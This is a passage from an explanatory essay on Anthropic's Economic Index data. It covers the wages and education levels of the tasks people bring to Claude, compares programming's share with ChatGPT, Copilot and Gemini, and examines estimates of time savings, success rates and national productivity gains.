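| August 2025 | $48.90 | $50.50 |
| November 2025 | $48.30 | $50.40 |
| February 2026 | $47.90 | $50.70 |

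The US average wage was about $37.30, so wages for tasks in February were roughly 28% above average on Claude.ai and roughly 36% above average in the API. The comparison is approximate because it combines two surveys. The task wages come from a May 2024 government survey of occupations. The national figure matches the $37.32 average wage at private employers outside farming in February 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

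Since the task wages all come from that one survey, the changes in the table reflect a different mix of tasks, not pay rises. Anthropic attributes the decline on Claude.ai mostly to an increase in simple factual questions and to coding work moving to the API. The Super Bowl advertisements can account for only part of it, because a dollar of the $1.40 decline had happened by November. The API figure rose by only 20 cents overall from August and dipped slightly in November, although PPC Land wrote that it had risen consistently.

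Like the occupational shares, the wage depends on the task rather than the person typing, so the nurse's script counts at the wages of people who repair software. The measure also can't separate the harder and easier parts of a single job. If only legal secretaries did the legal search, it would count at a secretary's wage, even though the education model classes it with lawyers' work.

Still, users seem to treat better-paid tasks as more demanding. Opus was Anthropic's most capable class of model in February, and it cost more to use. Anthropic found that paying Claude.ai users ran 55% of computer and mathematical tasks on Opus, compared with 45% of educational ones. For every additional $10 in a task's hourly wage, the share of conversations using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and by 2.8 points in the API. API customers choose a model for a whole workflow and pay for each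 token, so they have more reason to match the model to the job.

The amount of text that Claude processes and produces also rises with the wage, but unevenly. In Anthropic's June 2026 report, work conversations about the tasks of marketing managers, who earn about $80 an hour, used about 2.5 times as many tokens as those about the tasks of editors, who earn $37. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens. A pharmacist's question may be short and still need years of training to answer, so token counts are a poor guide to expertise in a single occupation.

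### Reading levels by type of output

The June report groups prompts from chat and Cowork conversations by what Claude produced and compares the schooling needed to understand them. Anthropic found that prompts that led to an academic paper required the most, with an average of more than 16 years, about the level of a bachelor's degree. Of these prompts, 15% required 20 years or more, the level of a PhD. Prompts that led to recipes or guidance required fewer than ten years.

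These differences help explain why the overall average is so modest, since guidance is one of the most common outputs. Academic papers are also typical of coursework, so some of the most advanced writing comes from students and is little evidence of which jobs Claude is most useful in. Requests for an academic paper and a database query could both score well above the average, but only the database query is likely to come from someone at work.

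### Skill or style?

One objection is that prompt education measures style and jargon more than skill. Claude scores only the words in the prompt, without information about the education of the person who wrote or pasted them. A surgeon who asks in everyday words whether a patient can fly after an operation would get a lower score than a student who pastes in a physics abstract and asks for a summary, even though the surgeon has the advanced training.

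In the June report, Claude also scored its own responses on the same scale, which helps show how much style affects the scores. Responses scored about one year higher than prompts on average, but Anthropic reports larger gaps for some requests: 2.6 years for images and graphics, 1.9 for games, and 1.7 for apps and websites. A request for a game and the response that delivers it concern the same piece of work, so the gap must come from how each is written and from the technical detail Claude adds. Anthropic suggests that some of it is a difference in register, since prompts are often terse and informal while Claude tends to answer in polished prose.

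A two-year shift from wording and detail is large on this scale. It is more than the 1.2-year gap between Claude's tasks and the US average, though that gap comes from the task model rather than from prompts. It is also nearly half the 4.7-year gap between software prompts and prompts about personal life. Differences of a few tenths of a year, such as the fall between November and February, could easily come from people writing more casually.

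For some outputs, prompts and responses had almost the same education level. Responses were 0.3 years higher for emails, equal for academic papers, and 0.1 years lower for blog posts. Anthropic attributes this to people often pasting in a draft or source material written in the same register as the text they want back. In those conversations, prompt education largely measures the pasted text, which may be someone else's work.

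Prompt education is also a poor guide to whether users could have done the task without Claude. A user may describe a task in simple language without knowing how to do it, or in technical language because they do it every day. Between November and February, prompt education fell by 0.3 years, while the share of conversations in which Claude judged that the user could not have done the task alone rose from 12.1% to 12.2%, according to Business Data Solutions.

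Prompts took more schooling to understand in occupations where a larger share of workers had degrees, which is the best evidence that the measure captures more than style. Anthropic averaged prompt education over each occupation's tasks and compared the result with the share of the occupation's workers aged 25 and over who hold at least a bachelor's degree. The degree figures came from a large US household survey in 2022 and 2023. If the scores reflected only individual writing habits, such as long sentences or formality, they should not rise with workers' education in this way.

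But the comparison can't rule out that Claude's education scores partly reflect jargon. Legal questions contain legal terms, for example, so a score based on vocabulary could still match lawyers' high level of education. Claude also assigns the occupational task and the education score from the same text, so technical vocabulary could push a conversation toward both a graduate occupation and a higher score. Anthropic's chart makes the pattern look neater by sorting the occupations into 20 equal groups and plotting only the group averages, which hides how much single occupations stray from the pattern. The comparison also can't confirm the figure of 12.2 years, and Anthropic thinks Claude may somewhat underestimate the schooling needed for many tasks.

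The claim that Claude's work needs more education than average doesn't depend on this measure, though. Predicted task education uses O*NET's wording instead of the users', and the wage figures use neither wording once Claude has assigned the task. Both place Claude's tasks above the national average. Like prompt education, both can be wrong if Claude misreads what the user wrote, because Claude chooses the task label from it. But a wrong label often names a related task with similar schooling and pay. Such errors would make the estimates less precise, but they are unlikely to produce a gap of more than a year in schooling or $10 an hour in pay.

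## Why does programming lead, and would other AI services show the same?

People use ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot at work mainly for writing and finding information, and programming comes well behind. But programming's share of that use is still larger than programmers' share of the workforce, so part of its lead on Claude probably has causes that apply to every AI service. Models may be especially good at programming, the results may be easy to check, and AI may fit easily into programmers' existing tools. Claude may also attract more programmers than its rivals do, and Anthropic builds products for them, which would raise programming's share only on Claude.

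### ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini

OpenAI's ChatGPT has far more users than Claude. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about programming. They drew about 1.1 million conversations from the Free, Plus and Pro plans between 15 May 2024 and 26 June 2025, and classified one message from each. The sample excludes OpenAI's API, business and education plans, users who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users, users who had opted out of model training, and deleted conversations.

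Comparing ChatGPT's 4.2% for programming with Claude's 34% exaggerates the difference, because Claude's figure covers the Computer and Mathematical group, which includes more than programming. ChatGPT's nearest equivalent is technical help, which combines programming with calculations (3%) and data analysis (0.4%) and totals 7.6%. By that measure, Claude.ai's share is about four and a half times ChatGPT's, rather than eight times.

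Work also made up a smaller share of ChatGPT use, at 27% of messages in June 2025 compared with 46% of Claude.ai conversations that November. Writing was the largest category of ChatGPT work messages, at 40%, while technical help made up just over 10%. On Claude.ai, programming probably makes up nearly half of work conversations.

Another difference is that Anthropic labels a whole conversation, while OpenAI's researchers labeled a single message, using up to ten earlier messages as context. If the nurse fixes the overtime script with ChatGPT and the sampled message is a thank-you, that message may count as chitchat instead of programming.

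ChatGPT may handle more programming than Claude even though programming is a smaller share of its use. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT had more than ten times as many visitors as Claude in April 2025. If visitors to both were equally active, programming's 4.2% share of ChatGPT use would be larger in total than its 34% share of Claude use.

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied a representative sample of about 100,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, a free public chatbot, from January to September 2024. People most often wanted to learn something or to communicate. Computer and mathematical jobs ranked among the top groups, along with sales and office work, but the ranking used an "applicability score" rather than share of usage.

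The score counts a work activity if it makes up at least 0.05% of use, then adjusts for how often Copilot completed the activity and how much of it Copilot could handle. An activity with 5% of use therefore gets no more weight for being common than one with 0.05%. The high score suggests that Copilot was useful for much of what programmers do, but it doesn't show how much people used Copilot for programming.

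Newer figures are available for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version companies buy for their staff. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 175,274 prompts from its chat window from 16 to 22 February 2026. The sample excludes educational institutions, data that European rules keep in the EU, and anything people do with Copilot directly inside a document or email. Text editing alone accounted for almost a quarter of prompts. Technical help made up 14%, somewhat more than its share of ChatGPT's work messages, though the category includes analyzing Excel data.

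Companies that buy ChatGPT use it for more technical work than the public does. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, classified 8.7 million messages from 973 organizations, sent about six months after each organization adopted ChatGPT Enterprise. In a given week, more than half of active users wrote documentation or other technical text, and nearly half did what the researchers call technical digital work. Both categories, along with drafting messages to other people, also made up large shares of all messages.

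*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 14.65 million interactions with Gemini from 6 to 19 April 2026. It compared each occupational group's share of US work use with its share of US employment. Computer and mathematical jobs were among the three most over-represented groups, along with business and finance, and the arts. The sample covers the Gemini app, Google's AI search and free use of its API. It leaves out the paid API, Google's office software and its coding tool Antigravity, so it probably misses much professional programming.

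| Service | Sample dates | What the study counts | Programming, or the nearest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | November 2025 | Conversations | 34% computer and mathematical tasks |
| ChatGPT, consumer plans | May 2024 to June 2025 | Messages | 4.2% programming, 7.6% technical help |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | October 2025 to March 2026 | Active users in a week | Nearly half do technical digital work |
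| Microsoft 365 Copilot | February 2026 | Prompts | 14% technical help |
| Gemini | April 2026 | Interactions | Among the three most over-represented groups |

### What models can do

Economists often measure what AI could do with scores from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study led by OpenAI researchers. *GPTs are GPTs* scores each task by whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering its quality, meaning that whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. A task scores 1 if the model alone could save that much time, 0.5 if the model would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. These scores are the basis of theoretical exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a model could in principle make at least twice as fast.

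In a 2026 paper on the labor market, Anthropic used the scores to estimate theoretical exposure at 94% for computer and mathematical jobs and 90% for office and administrative jobs. If people used Claude wherever it could save them time, usage per worker would be similar in the two groups. But office work made up only about 8% of Claude.ai usage in November 2025, against 34% for programming, even though it employs far more people. This measure of capability can't explain a gap that large.

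Capability does help explain which tasks people bring to Claude at all. The next table compares human raters' 2023 scores for O*NET tasks with Anthropic's figures for Claude usage across the first four editions of the Index.

| Score | Share of O*NET tasks | Share of Claude usage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the model alone is enough) | 15% | 68% |
| 0.5 (it needs extra software) | 32% | 29% |
| 0 (no such saving) | 53% | 3% |

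97% of usage falls on tasks that the raters considered feasible. Tasks with the top score get about four and a half times the usage expected from their number, while those with a score of 0 get almost no usage. But many feasible tasks get little use. Anthropic gives the example of authorizing drug refills and passing prescription details to pharmacies, which has the top score but hadn't appeared in its data.

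Programming and office work may also differ more than their similar figures suggest. Anthropic describes the 94% and 90% as average scores, but an average of 90% would require at least 80% of office tasks to score 1. The human raters in 2023 found that only 3% of US workers had jobs in which more than half the tasks scored 1, and office jobs alone employ many more people than that. The percentages are therefore probably the shares of tasks that score above 0. If more programming tasks score 1 and more office tasks score 0.5, models could do more programming than office work without extra software.

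The scores are also old and coarse. Cutting a three-hour repair to ten minutes earns the same score as cutting a ten-minute email to five. The raters knew language models well, but they came from a narrow range of occupations and often judged an activity without knowing which job it belonged to. They had in mind the models of early 2023, and programming with AI has changed a great deal since then. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can carry out a job over many steps, opening files and running commands. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, the share of individual Codex users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

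Eloundou and colleagues found that jobs relying heavily on programming or writing tend to have high exposure to language models. Because language models suit both kinds of work, something other than better models must explain why programming leads on Claude and writing leads on ChatGPT.

### How easily people can check the result

A programmer can run code and see whether it works, often within seconds, while a manager who asks for a strategy memo may not know for months whether the advice was good. Johnston and colleagues describe software as "comparatively easy to verify" when they explain what OpenAI designed Codex for, but they don't test whether easy verification leads people to use AI more.

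Work that is easy to check doesn't necessarily succeed more often. By Claude's own estimate, software requests on Claude.ai succeed less often than those about personal life. ChatGPT users also seem less satisfied with technical help than with most other uses. In the study of consumer plans, Chatterji and colleagues judged satisfaction from users' next messages. Good reactions outnumbered bad ones by 2.7 to 1 for technical help and by more than 7 to 1 for self-expression, which includes chitchat and games.

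Both results could mean that programming requests are harder, or that people notice the failures more. A broken script produces an error message, while users tend to accept a mediocre birthday poem. If failures are easy to notice, a programmer can reasonably try a model that is often wrong, because a bad answer wastes only a few minutes and rarely reaches a customer.

The need for human checking probably also holds back use in other fields. Anthropic lists human verification, legal limits and the need for particular software among the reasons that use lags behind capability. If a pharmacist must review every prescription anyway, a faster draft saves less time than the exposure score implies.

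This is a plausible explanation for why programming is over-represented across AI services, but the evidence for it is indirect. It also can't explain why the services differ, because code from ChatGPT is as easy to test as code from Claude.

### How well AI fits the tools of the trade

Programmers keep most of their work in text files that a coding tool can open, change and run. Office work is often spread over an email account, a calendar, a personnel system and colleagues' memories. A model may be able to write the right reply to a supplier but have no record that the supplier called yesterday. Many tasks that score 0.5 need software to fill such gaps, and companies built that software early for programming. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues were already citing GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as people type, as an example.

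OpenAI's data on Codex give the best evidence that the setting matters. Johnston and colleagues compared people with individual accounts, people with accounts through an organization, and OpenAI's own staff. In the four weeks to 11 June 2026, Codex produced 16.5% of the tokens that individual users got from Codex and ChatGPT combined, compared with 63.3% for organizational users and 99.8% for OpenAI's staff. The researchers argue that if only the model's ability mattered, use should look similar wherever people have the same model. They attribute the differences to factors such as access to files, workers' skills, managers' expectations and ways of reviewing the output.

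OpenAI's staff also use Codex for a wider range of work, including recruiting, sales and planning. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. This suggests that programming's lead shrinks once other workers have AI connected to their files and can learn from colleagues how to use it. OpenAI is an extreme case, though, because its staff know the models well and can use them without limits.

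The same explanation fits Microsoft 365 Copilot. It opens next to people's documents, email and meeting notes, and they use it mostly to edit text and look things up. Even software development and IT staff, who make more programming requests than most of their colleagues, use only 20% of their prompts for programming. They probably do much of their programming in other tools.

### Who Claude's customers are

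One simple reason Claude is used so much for programming is that many of its users are programmers. About 30% of the people in Anthropic's June 2026 survey worked in computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers. Managers were also over-represented, while people who drive, cook or build for a living were under-represented.

The survey can't show exactly what share of Claude users are programmers. Anthropic invited a random sample of users, but those who answered may differ from those who didn't. It also dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions between mid-May and early June, which favors people who use Claude heavily at work. Only 12% of respondents in the final sample were women. The share of programmers among all Claude users could be well below 30%.

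The Microsoft figures allow a rough test of how much the mix of customers matters. Counts and colleagues found that 20% of Microsoft 365 Copilot prompts from software and IT staff were about programming, while 5% is typical of the other occupations in their data. If software and IT staff sent 30% of all prompts, the overall programming share would be about 10%. Even if they sent every prompt, it would be only 20%, compared with 34% on Claude.ai.

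The test may underestimate how much of Claude's lead comes from having more programmers among its customers. Another 37% of the software and IT staff's prompts were requests for information, and some of these would count as computer and mathematical tasks under Anthropic's procedure. A programmer may also send many more prompts than a colleague in sales. But the customer mix probably doesn't explain all of the lead, because the same programmers use different products for different things.

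People in other jobs also do technical work. At the average organization with ChatGPT Enterprise, engineering and technical staff made up about 11% of active users, according to Chatterji and colleagues. That figure is probably too low, because the total includes users with no known job title. Still, it is far below the nearly half of users who did some technical digital work in a given week, though a single request was enough to be counted.

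It is also hard to separate the effect of who Claude's customers are from the effect of what Anthropic offers, because programmers may have chosen Claude because it suited their work. The customer mix is also changing. Anthropic describes its early adopters as highly technical and says that its most recent users bring lower-paid tasks.

### What Anthropic sells, and the rise of coding agents

Claude Code increases programming's share of Anthropic's traffic, but programming already led before Claude Code was released. In the first edition of the Index, 37% of conversations matched computer and mathematical tasks. Those conversations date from December 2024, two months before the release. Claude users were already using the ordinary chat window for programming far more than ChatGPT users were.

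Since then, Claude Code has moved much of that work out of the chat window. It also leads programmers to use Anthropic's strongest models more. In the June report, Anthropic found that 54% of Claude Code sessions ran on Opus, compared with 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork. If a stronger model gives programmers better results, they have more reason to return.

OpenAI and Microsoft have seen a similar shift. Technical help fell from 12% of all ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to about 5% a year later, and from 18% to just over 10% of work messages. Chatterji and colleagues, who studied consumer plans, suggest that programmers had moved to the API and coding agents. Programming's share of Microsoft 365 Copilot requests also fell between June and September 2025. Counts and colleagues think people may have switched to GitHub Copilot and similar tools, but haven't confirmed it.

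Studies of chat alone therefore understate programming at every company. Usage can also change within months. According to Chatterji and colleagues, Codex produced few of the tokens generated through ChatGPT Enterprise up to March 2026. By June it produced most of the tokens generated by OpenAI's business customers. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the later one also covers a plan for smaller businesses, but much of the difference probably reflects a rapid move to agents.

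Software work is the largest category of Codex use among individuals, organizations and OpenAI's staff alike. It includes writing and testing code, working out how existing programs function, and managing the systems they run on. Johnston and colleagues also found that the number of non-developers using Codex is growing faster than the number of developers, so programming's share of Codex use may fall even as more people program with it.

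Counting tokens would give programming more weight on OpenAI's services, as it would on Claude.ai. Fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active individual users used Codex in the four weeks to 11 June, but they generated about a sixth of the tokens individuals got from Codex and ChatGPT. Programming might therefore lead when usage is measured in tokens, even though it would look like a specialty when measured by number of users.

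Comparing work use across chat services gives a rough idea of how much of programming's lead is common to AI services in general. Technical help makes up about 10% of work messages on ChatGPT and 14% of prompts on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is two and a half to three and a half times the 4% of US workers in computer and mathematical jobs. Programming's share of work conversations on Claude.ai is about twelve times that 4%. The categories don't match exactly, but AI's general suitability for programming seems to explain the lead on ChatGPT and Copilot, and Claude's customers and products seem to explain most of the additional lead on Claude.ai. Programming also leads in Codex, so its lead in coding agents is not particular to Anthropic, though its lead in ordinary chat is much more specific to Claude.

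## Does Claude save more time on work that needs more education?

By Claude's own estimates, it does. On Claude.ai, people finish tasks about nine times as fast when the prompts take a high school education to understand, and about 12 times as fast when they take a college degree. But Claude fails slightly more often on the college-level tasks, which cancels much of that advantage. Whether any advantage remains depends on how much the user loses when Claude fails.

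### How Claude estimates the speedup

To calculate a speedup, Anthropic has Claude read a conversation and estimate how long the user spent on the work with Claude, and how long a competent professional with the right skills, tools and background information would need to do it without AI. The speedup is the time without AI divided by the time with Claude, so if Claude cuts an hour's work to ten minutes, the speedup is six.

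Anthropic introduced this method two months before the January report, in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), which gives the wording of both questions. For the second estimate, Claude has to include the time the user spent typing, reading the answers, thinking and checking the results. It also has to include time spent running code or following the advice elsewhere, even though the conversation may not show it.

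Suppose Claude estimates that a professional would need 30 minutes to repair the nurse's overtime script and that the nurse spent five. The speedup is again six. But without Claude, the nurse might have spent a whole evening trying to understand the script. The speedup can understate what a beginner gains because it compares the time an expert would need alone with the time the actual user spent with Claude.

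In the November 2025 samples, Anthropic reported that the work in a Claude.ai conversation would take a person an average of 3.1 hours alone and 15 minutes with Claude. The work in an API record would take 1.7 hours alone and five minutes with Claude. Claude therefore saved more time per conversation in Claude.ai, nearly three hours compared with just over an hour and a half per API record. But the ratio of time alone to time with Claude was higher in the API, at about 20 to 1 compared with 12 to 1.

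The speedup is also higher on the API at every level of schooling. Anthropic suggests this may be because customers use the API for tasks that are easy to automate, or because API records cover one exchange at a time. The five minutes are hard to interpret because a program usually sends the request, and there may be nobody waiting for the answer.

Very long tasks pull these averages up. In the earlier study of 100,000 Claude.ai conversations, Anthropic limited the effect of extreme cases by first taking the median time for each O*NET task. The average time needed without Claude was then only 1.4 hours. The median conversation in that study saved 84% of the time, a speedup of about six times.

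### The difference between nine and twelve

Anthropic got the figures of nine and 12 by fitting a straight line to O*NET tasks with at least 100 conversations each. The line relates each task's average speedup to its average prompt education, not to the schooling the job requires.

An hour's work takes six minutes and 40 seconds at nine times the speed and five minutes at 12 times, so the college-level task saves less than two extra minutes per hour of work. The difference matters more for output, because someone who did only such tasks all day would finish a third more of them at 12 times the speed than at nine.

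Differences in task length have a larger effect on the hours saved. In the earlier study, Anthropic found that the management tasks people brought to Claude would take a person working alone an average of two hours and the legal tasks 1.8 hours, while food preparation, repair and transportation tasks would take 20 to 30 minutes. If Claude saved 80% of the time on each, it would save 96 minutes on a management task and 24 minutes on a half-hour repair task. Across the major occupational groups, average task length was strongly correlated with hourly wages (0.8, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

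Individual tasks don't always fit this pattern. Checking diagnostic images takes years of training, but Anthropic estimated a time saving of only 20%, probably because experts already do it quickly. The estimated saving was about 95% for compiling information from reports. It was 90% for healthcare support tasks, which tend to need less schooling, but 56% for hardware problems.

The two request clusters from the January report show why the estimated speedup rises with education. Claude estimated that software requests would take a professional 3.3 hours without it and requests about personal life 1.8 hours. Anthropic reported about 15 minutes with Claude for both, so the speedups are roughly 13-fold and sevenfold, and almost the entire difference comes from Claude's estimates of the time without it. If Claude overestimates that time for technical work, it will also overestimate how much more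 time educated workers save.

The larger speedup on complex requests doesn't seem to come from users handing over more of the work. Anthropic found that automation was about equally common at all levels of schooling in both the Claude.ai and API samples. Claude.ai users did leave slightly more decisions to Claude on complex tasks, but API customers did not.

### What happens when Claude fails

Claude judged that it had completed the task in 67% of Claude.ai conversations and 49% of API records. Anthropic suggests that the rate is higher on Claude.ai because users can clarify what they want and correct mistakes. On Claude.ai, the success rate was 70% for tasks below high school level and 66% for college-level tasks.

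In its national estimates, Anthropic accounts for failures by multiplying the natural logarithm of each speedup by the success rate. Logarithms allow ratios to be added and averaged, so that going from two to four times as fast counts the same as going from four to eight. The table shows the results of this adjustment for the two levels of schooling, along with the results of a harsher assumption about failures.

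| | High school (12 years) | College (16 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup | 9 | 12 |
| Success rate | 70% | 66% |
| Log of speedup × success rate | 1.54 | 1.64 |
| The same result as a speedup | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Speedup if every failure means starting again | 2.4 | 2.4 |

After the adjustment, the advantage of college-level tasks falls from a third to about 11%. The 70% in the table is for tasks slightly below high school level, so the true rate at 12 years is probably a little lower. If it were 69%, the high school figure would be 1.52 and the college advantage would be slightly larger. Anthropic also concludes that the advantage is smaller after the adjustment but doesn't disappear.

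Multiplying by the success rate makes sense if, as Anthropic argues, a task has many parts and people use Claude only for the parts it does well. Failures then waste almost no time. But suppose a task succeeds or fails as a whole, and after a failure the user does all of it alone. An hour of college-level work would take five minutes with Claude and, in 34% of cases, another hour without it, for an average of 25.4 minutes. An hour of high school-level work would average 24.7 minutes, so Claude would no longer save more time on college-level work.

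Most failures probably fall between these two cases, because people can often use part of a bad answer. Some are worse than either, such as a contract error that nobody notices until after the contract is signed. The claim that Claude saves proportionally more time on work that needs more education therefore depends on failures wasting little time, and the conversations don't show what happens afterward.

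### How good are the time estimates?

To test the estimates of how long tasks would take without AI, Anthropic first reworded the question and compared Claude's answers for 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share. The answers agreed closely, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.93. Because consistent answers can still be wrong, Anthropic also compared Claude's estimates with the recorded times for 1,000 tasks from open-source software projects.

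Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked these software tasks by length almost as well as the developers did. Its correlation with the true times was 0.44, and theirs was 0.50. The test was hard for Claude because it saw only a title and a short description, while the developers knew the code. The developers were clearly better on a measure that also reflects the size of the differences, scoring 0.67 to Claude's 0.46. When Anthropic gave Claude ten examples with their true times, its score on this second measure rose slightly to 0.48, but its ranking got worse.

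Claude's time estimates were too high for short tasks and too low for long ones. If work that needs more schooling also takes longer, this error would make the link between schooling and time saved look weaker than it is. The opposite error is also possible, because Claude estimates both schooling and time from the same text and may assume that anything written in technical language takes a long time. A test on software tasks alone can't show which error is larger.

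METR (2026) checked such estimates on conversations with coding agents, which contain much more information than a short task description. It compared a language model's time estimates with 34 estimates from METR staff, mostly for work they had done themselves. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the staff's, and the correlation was 0.83. But the sample was small, and the staff were also only estimating how long the work would have taken without AI.

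As part of Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers, METR later tested Claude's judgments against known completion times from an earlier study of developers. Anthropic said the early results showed a correlation between the two, but gave no figure for its strength. The results also suggested that newer models save users considerably more time than older ones. These results support using Claude to rank tasks or compare models, but a twofold error would still be larger than the difference between nine and 12.

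Experiments that measure time directly have found smaller savings than the 89% implied by a ninefold speedup. Anthropic lists earlier randomized trials with savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and some in which AI slowed people down. Some of these trials tested older models. They also counted work that doesn't appear in a conversation with Claude, such as fitting code into a larger program. One trial that followed software features from start to finish found no time saving.

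### Success on longer tasks

Longer tasks fail more often, especially in the API. Anthropic found that API success fell from around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% for those that would take five hours or more. A straight line fitted to the results crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell more slowly, and the line would reach 50% at about 19 hours.

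The 19-hour figure is an extrapolation, and it doesn't mean that Claude can work alone for 19 hours, because people on Claude.ai can divide a long job into steps and correct each one. Someone writing a business plan might ask for an outline, reject half of it, and work through the sections one by one. Whether that conversation succeeds depends on the user's work as well as Claude's.

The line for the API also describes the average O*NET task better than the average request. The average request involved 1.7 hours of work, and the line gives a success rate above 50% for work of that length, but the overall rate was 49%. This is probably because the line counts each kind of task once, while the overall rate gives more weight to common tasks. If so, the most common API tasks, many of them in programming, fail more often than others of the same length.

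Users also choose which tasks to bring to Claude. If they avoid requests they expect to fail, the observed success rate will be higher than Claude's rate on all tasks of that length. A better model may not raise the observed rate, because people may respond by asking for harder things. Anthropic points out both problems. They also affect the comparison by education level, because a lawyer may know better than a first-time user which research tasks not to give Claude.

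METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people attempt most of the tasks, and the average time of those who succeed is used as the task's length. METR then fits a curve relating each model's success rate to task length, and the model's time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model takes to do them.

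By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two hours, and the newer Opus 4.5 about five hours. Sonnet's two hours are not far from the 3.5 hours in the API data, given how uncertain the human times are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

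The January report's success rates of 66% and 70% come from models that newer ones have far surpassed. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were rapidly getting better at the skills needed for AI research, and that their abilities were getting harder to measure. In May, METR had already warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, eight times Sonnet 4.5's horizon.

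Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks get little harder for AI between two and 30 minutes of human time. It is therefore much easier for a model to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is also a reason to distrust a straight line that runs to 19 hours.

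In everyday use, the newest models still do much worse than their horizons on METR's tasks would imply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's coding agents performed on its own staff's research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on model training but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models.

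*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from these data and similar figures from Google that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam calculated that, for an 80% chance of success, horizons projected from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap is expected, because METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria for success. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

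OpenAI's 46% is close to what Anthropic's API data showed for tasks of that length a year earlier, with a much weaker model. OpenAI's researchers were probably giving their agents harder work than a typical API customer gave Claude in 2025, so the similar figures don't mean that AI stopped improving. Anthropic had warned about this effect.

### From single tasks to national productivity

In January, Anthropic used these speedups to estimate that Claude could raise annual growth in US labor productivity, the amount produced per hour of work, by 1.8 percentage points for ten years. That would double the growth rate since 2019.

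The calculation relies on Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics for adding up many small improvements. In this case, it says that each task contributes to national productivity in proportion to its share of all wages:

total gain = w₁ ln(s₁) + w₂ ln(s₂) + … + wₙ ln(sₙ)

Here, s is a task's speedup and w is its share of US wages. Anthropic calculated w by multiplying each occupation's share of US wages by the share of working time its workers spend on the task. O*NET doesn't provide those time shares, so Claude estimated them too. For example, it estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code.

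Suppose programmers earned 1% of all US wages and Claude made 23% of their work nine times as fast. The national gain would be 0.01 × 0.23 × 2.2, or about half a percent, where 2.2 is the natural log of 9. Anthropic adds up these gains, counting tasks missing from its data as zero, and spreads the total over ten years. A total of about 18% gives the 1.8 percentage points a year.

Software developers account for 19% of the total gain, according to Anthropic, followed by general managers at about 6%, market research and marketing specialists at 5%, customer service representatives at 4%, and secondary school teachers at 3%. Restaurants, retail, construction and healthcare delivery contribute little, mostly because few of their tasks appear in the data. Nationally, then, educated workers gain more mainly because Claude speeds up more of their tasks, and less because it speeds up each task more.

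The estimate assumes that every US worker who does these tasks will use AI for them within ten years, that companies will invest more as productivity rises, and that AI will get no better than it was in late 2025. The first assumption probably makes the figure too high, and the last probably makes it too low. Anthropic calls the result an exploration of current usage patterns, not a prediction.

The API data also gave 1.8 points. API use covers fewer tasks, which lowers the total, but larger speedups roughly offset this. After adjusting for success, Anthropic got 1.2 points from the Claude.ai data and 1.0 from the API data. Even one extra point a year would return US productivity growth to its rates of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

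The result depends heavily on how Anthropic treats rare tasks. The main estimate of 1.8 points a year includes only tasks with at least 200 conversations in the sample of a million. When Anthropic included every task above the privacy minimum of 15, the estimate rose to about five points a year. Claude's speedup on the common tasks was the same in both versions, so the increase came from counting the rare tasks as sped up instead of unchanged.

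Anthropic chose the cut-off of 200 because it reproduced the 1.8 points from its earlier study, so the agreement between the two estimates doesn't independently confirm either one. Leaving out rare tasks is still more cautious, because fifteen conversations among a million, from users all over the world, are weak evidence that everyone in a US occupation could do that task many times faster.

### When the rest of the job doesn't speed up

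Hulten's theorem works best for small changes, and a ninefold speedup is large. A teacher who uses Claude to plan lessons in a tenth of the time still has to spend the same hours in the classroom, and extra lesson plans are of little use without extra lessons. Anthropic therefore ran a second calculation in which tasks like classroom teaching limit the gains from speeding up the rest of the job.

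It combines the speedups within each occupation using a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

job speedup = (f₁s₁^ρ + f₂s₂^ρ + … + fₙsₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

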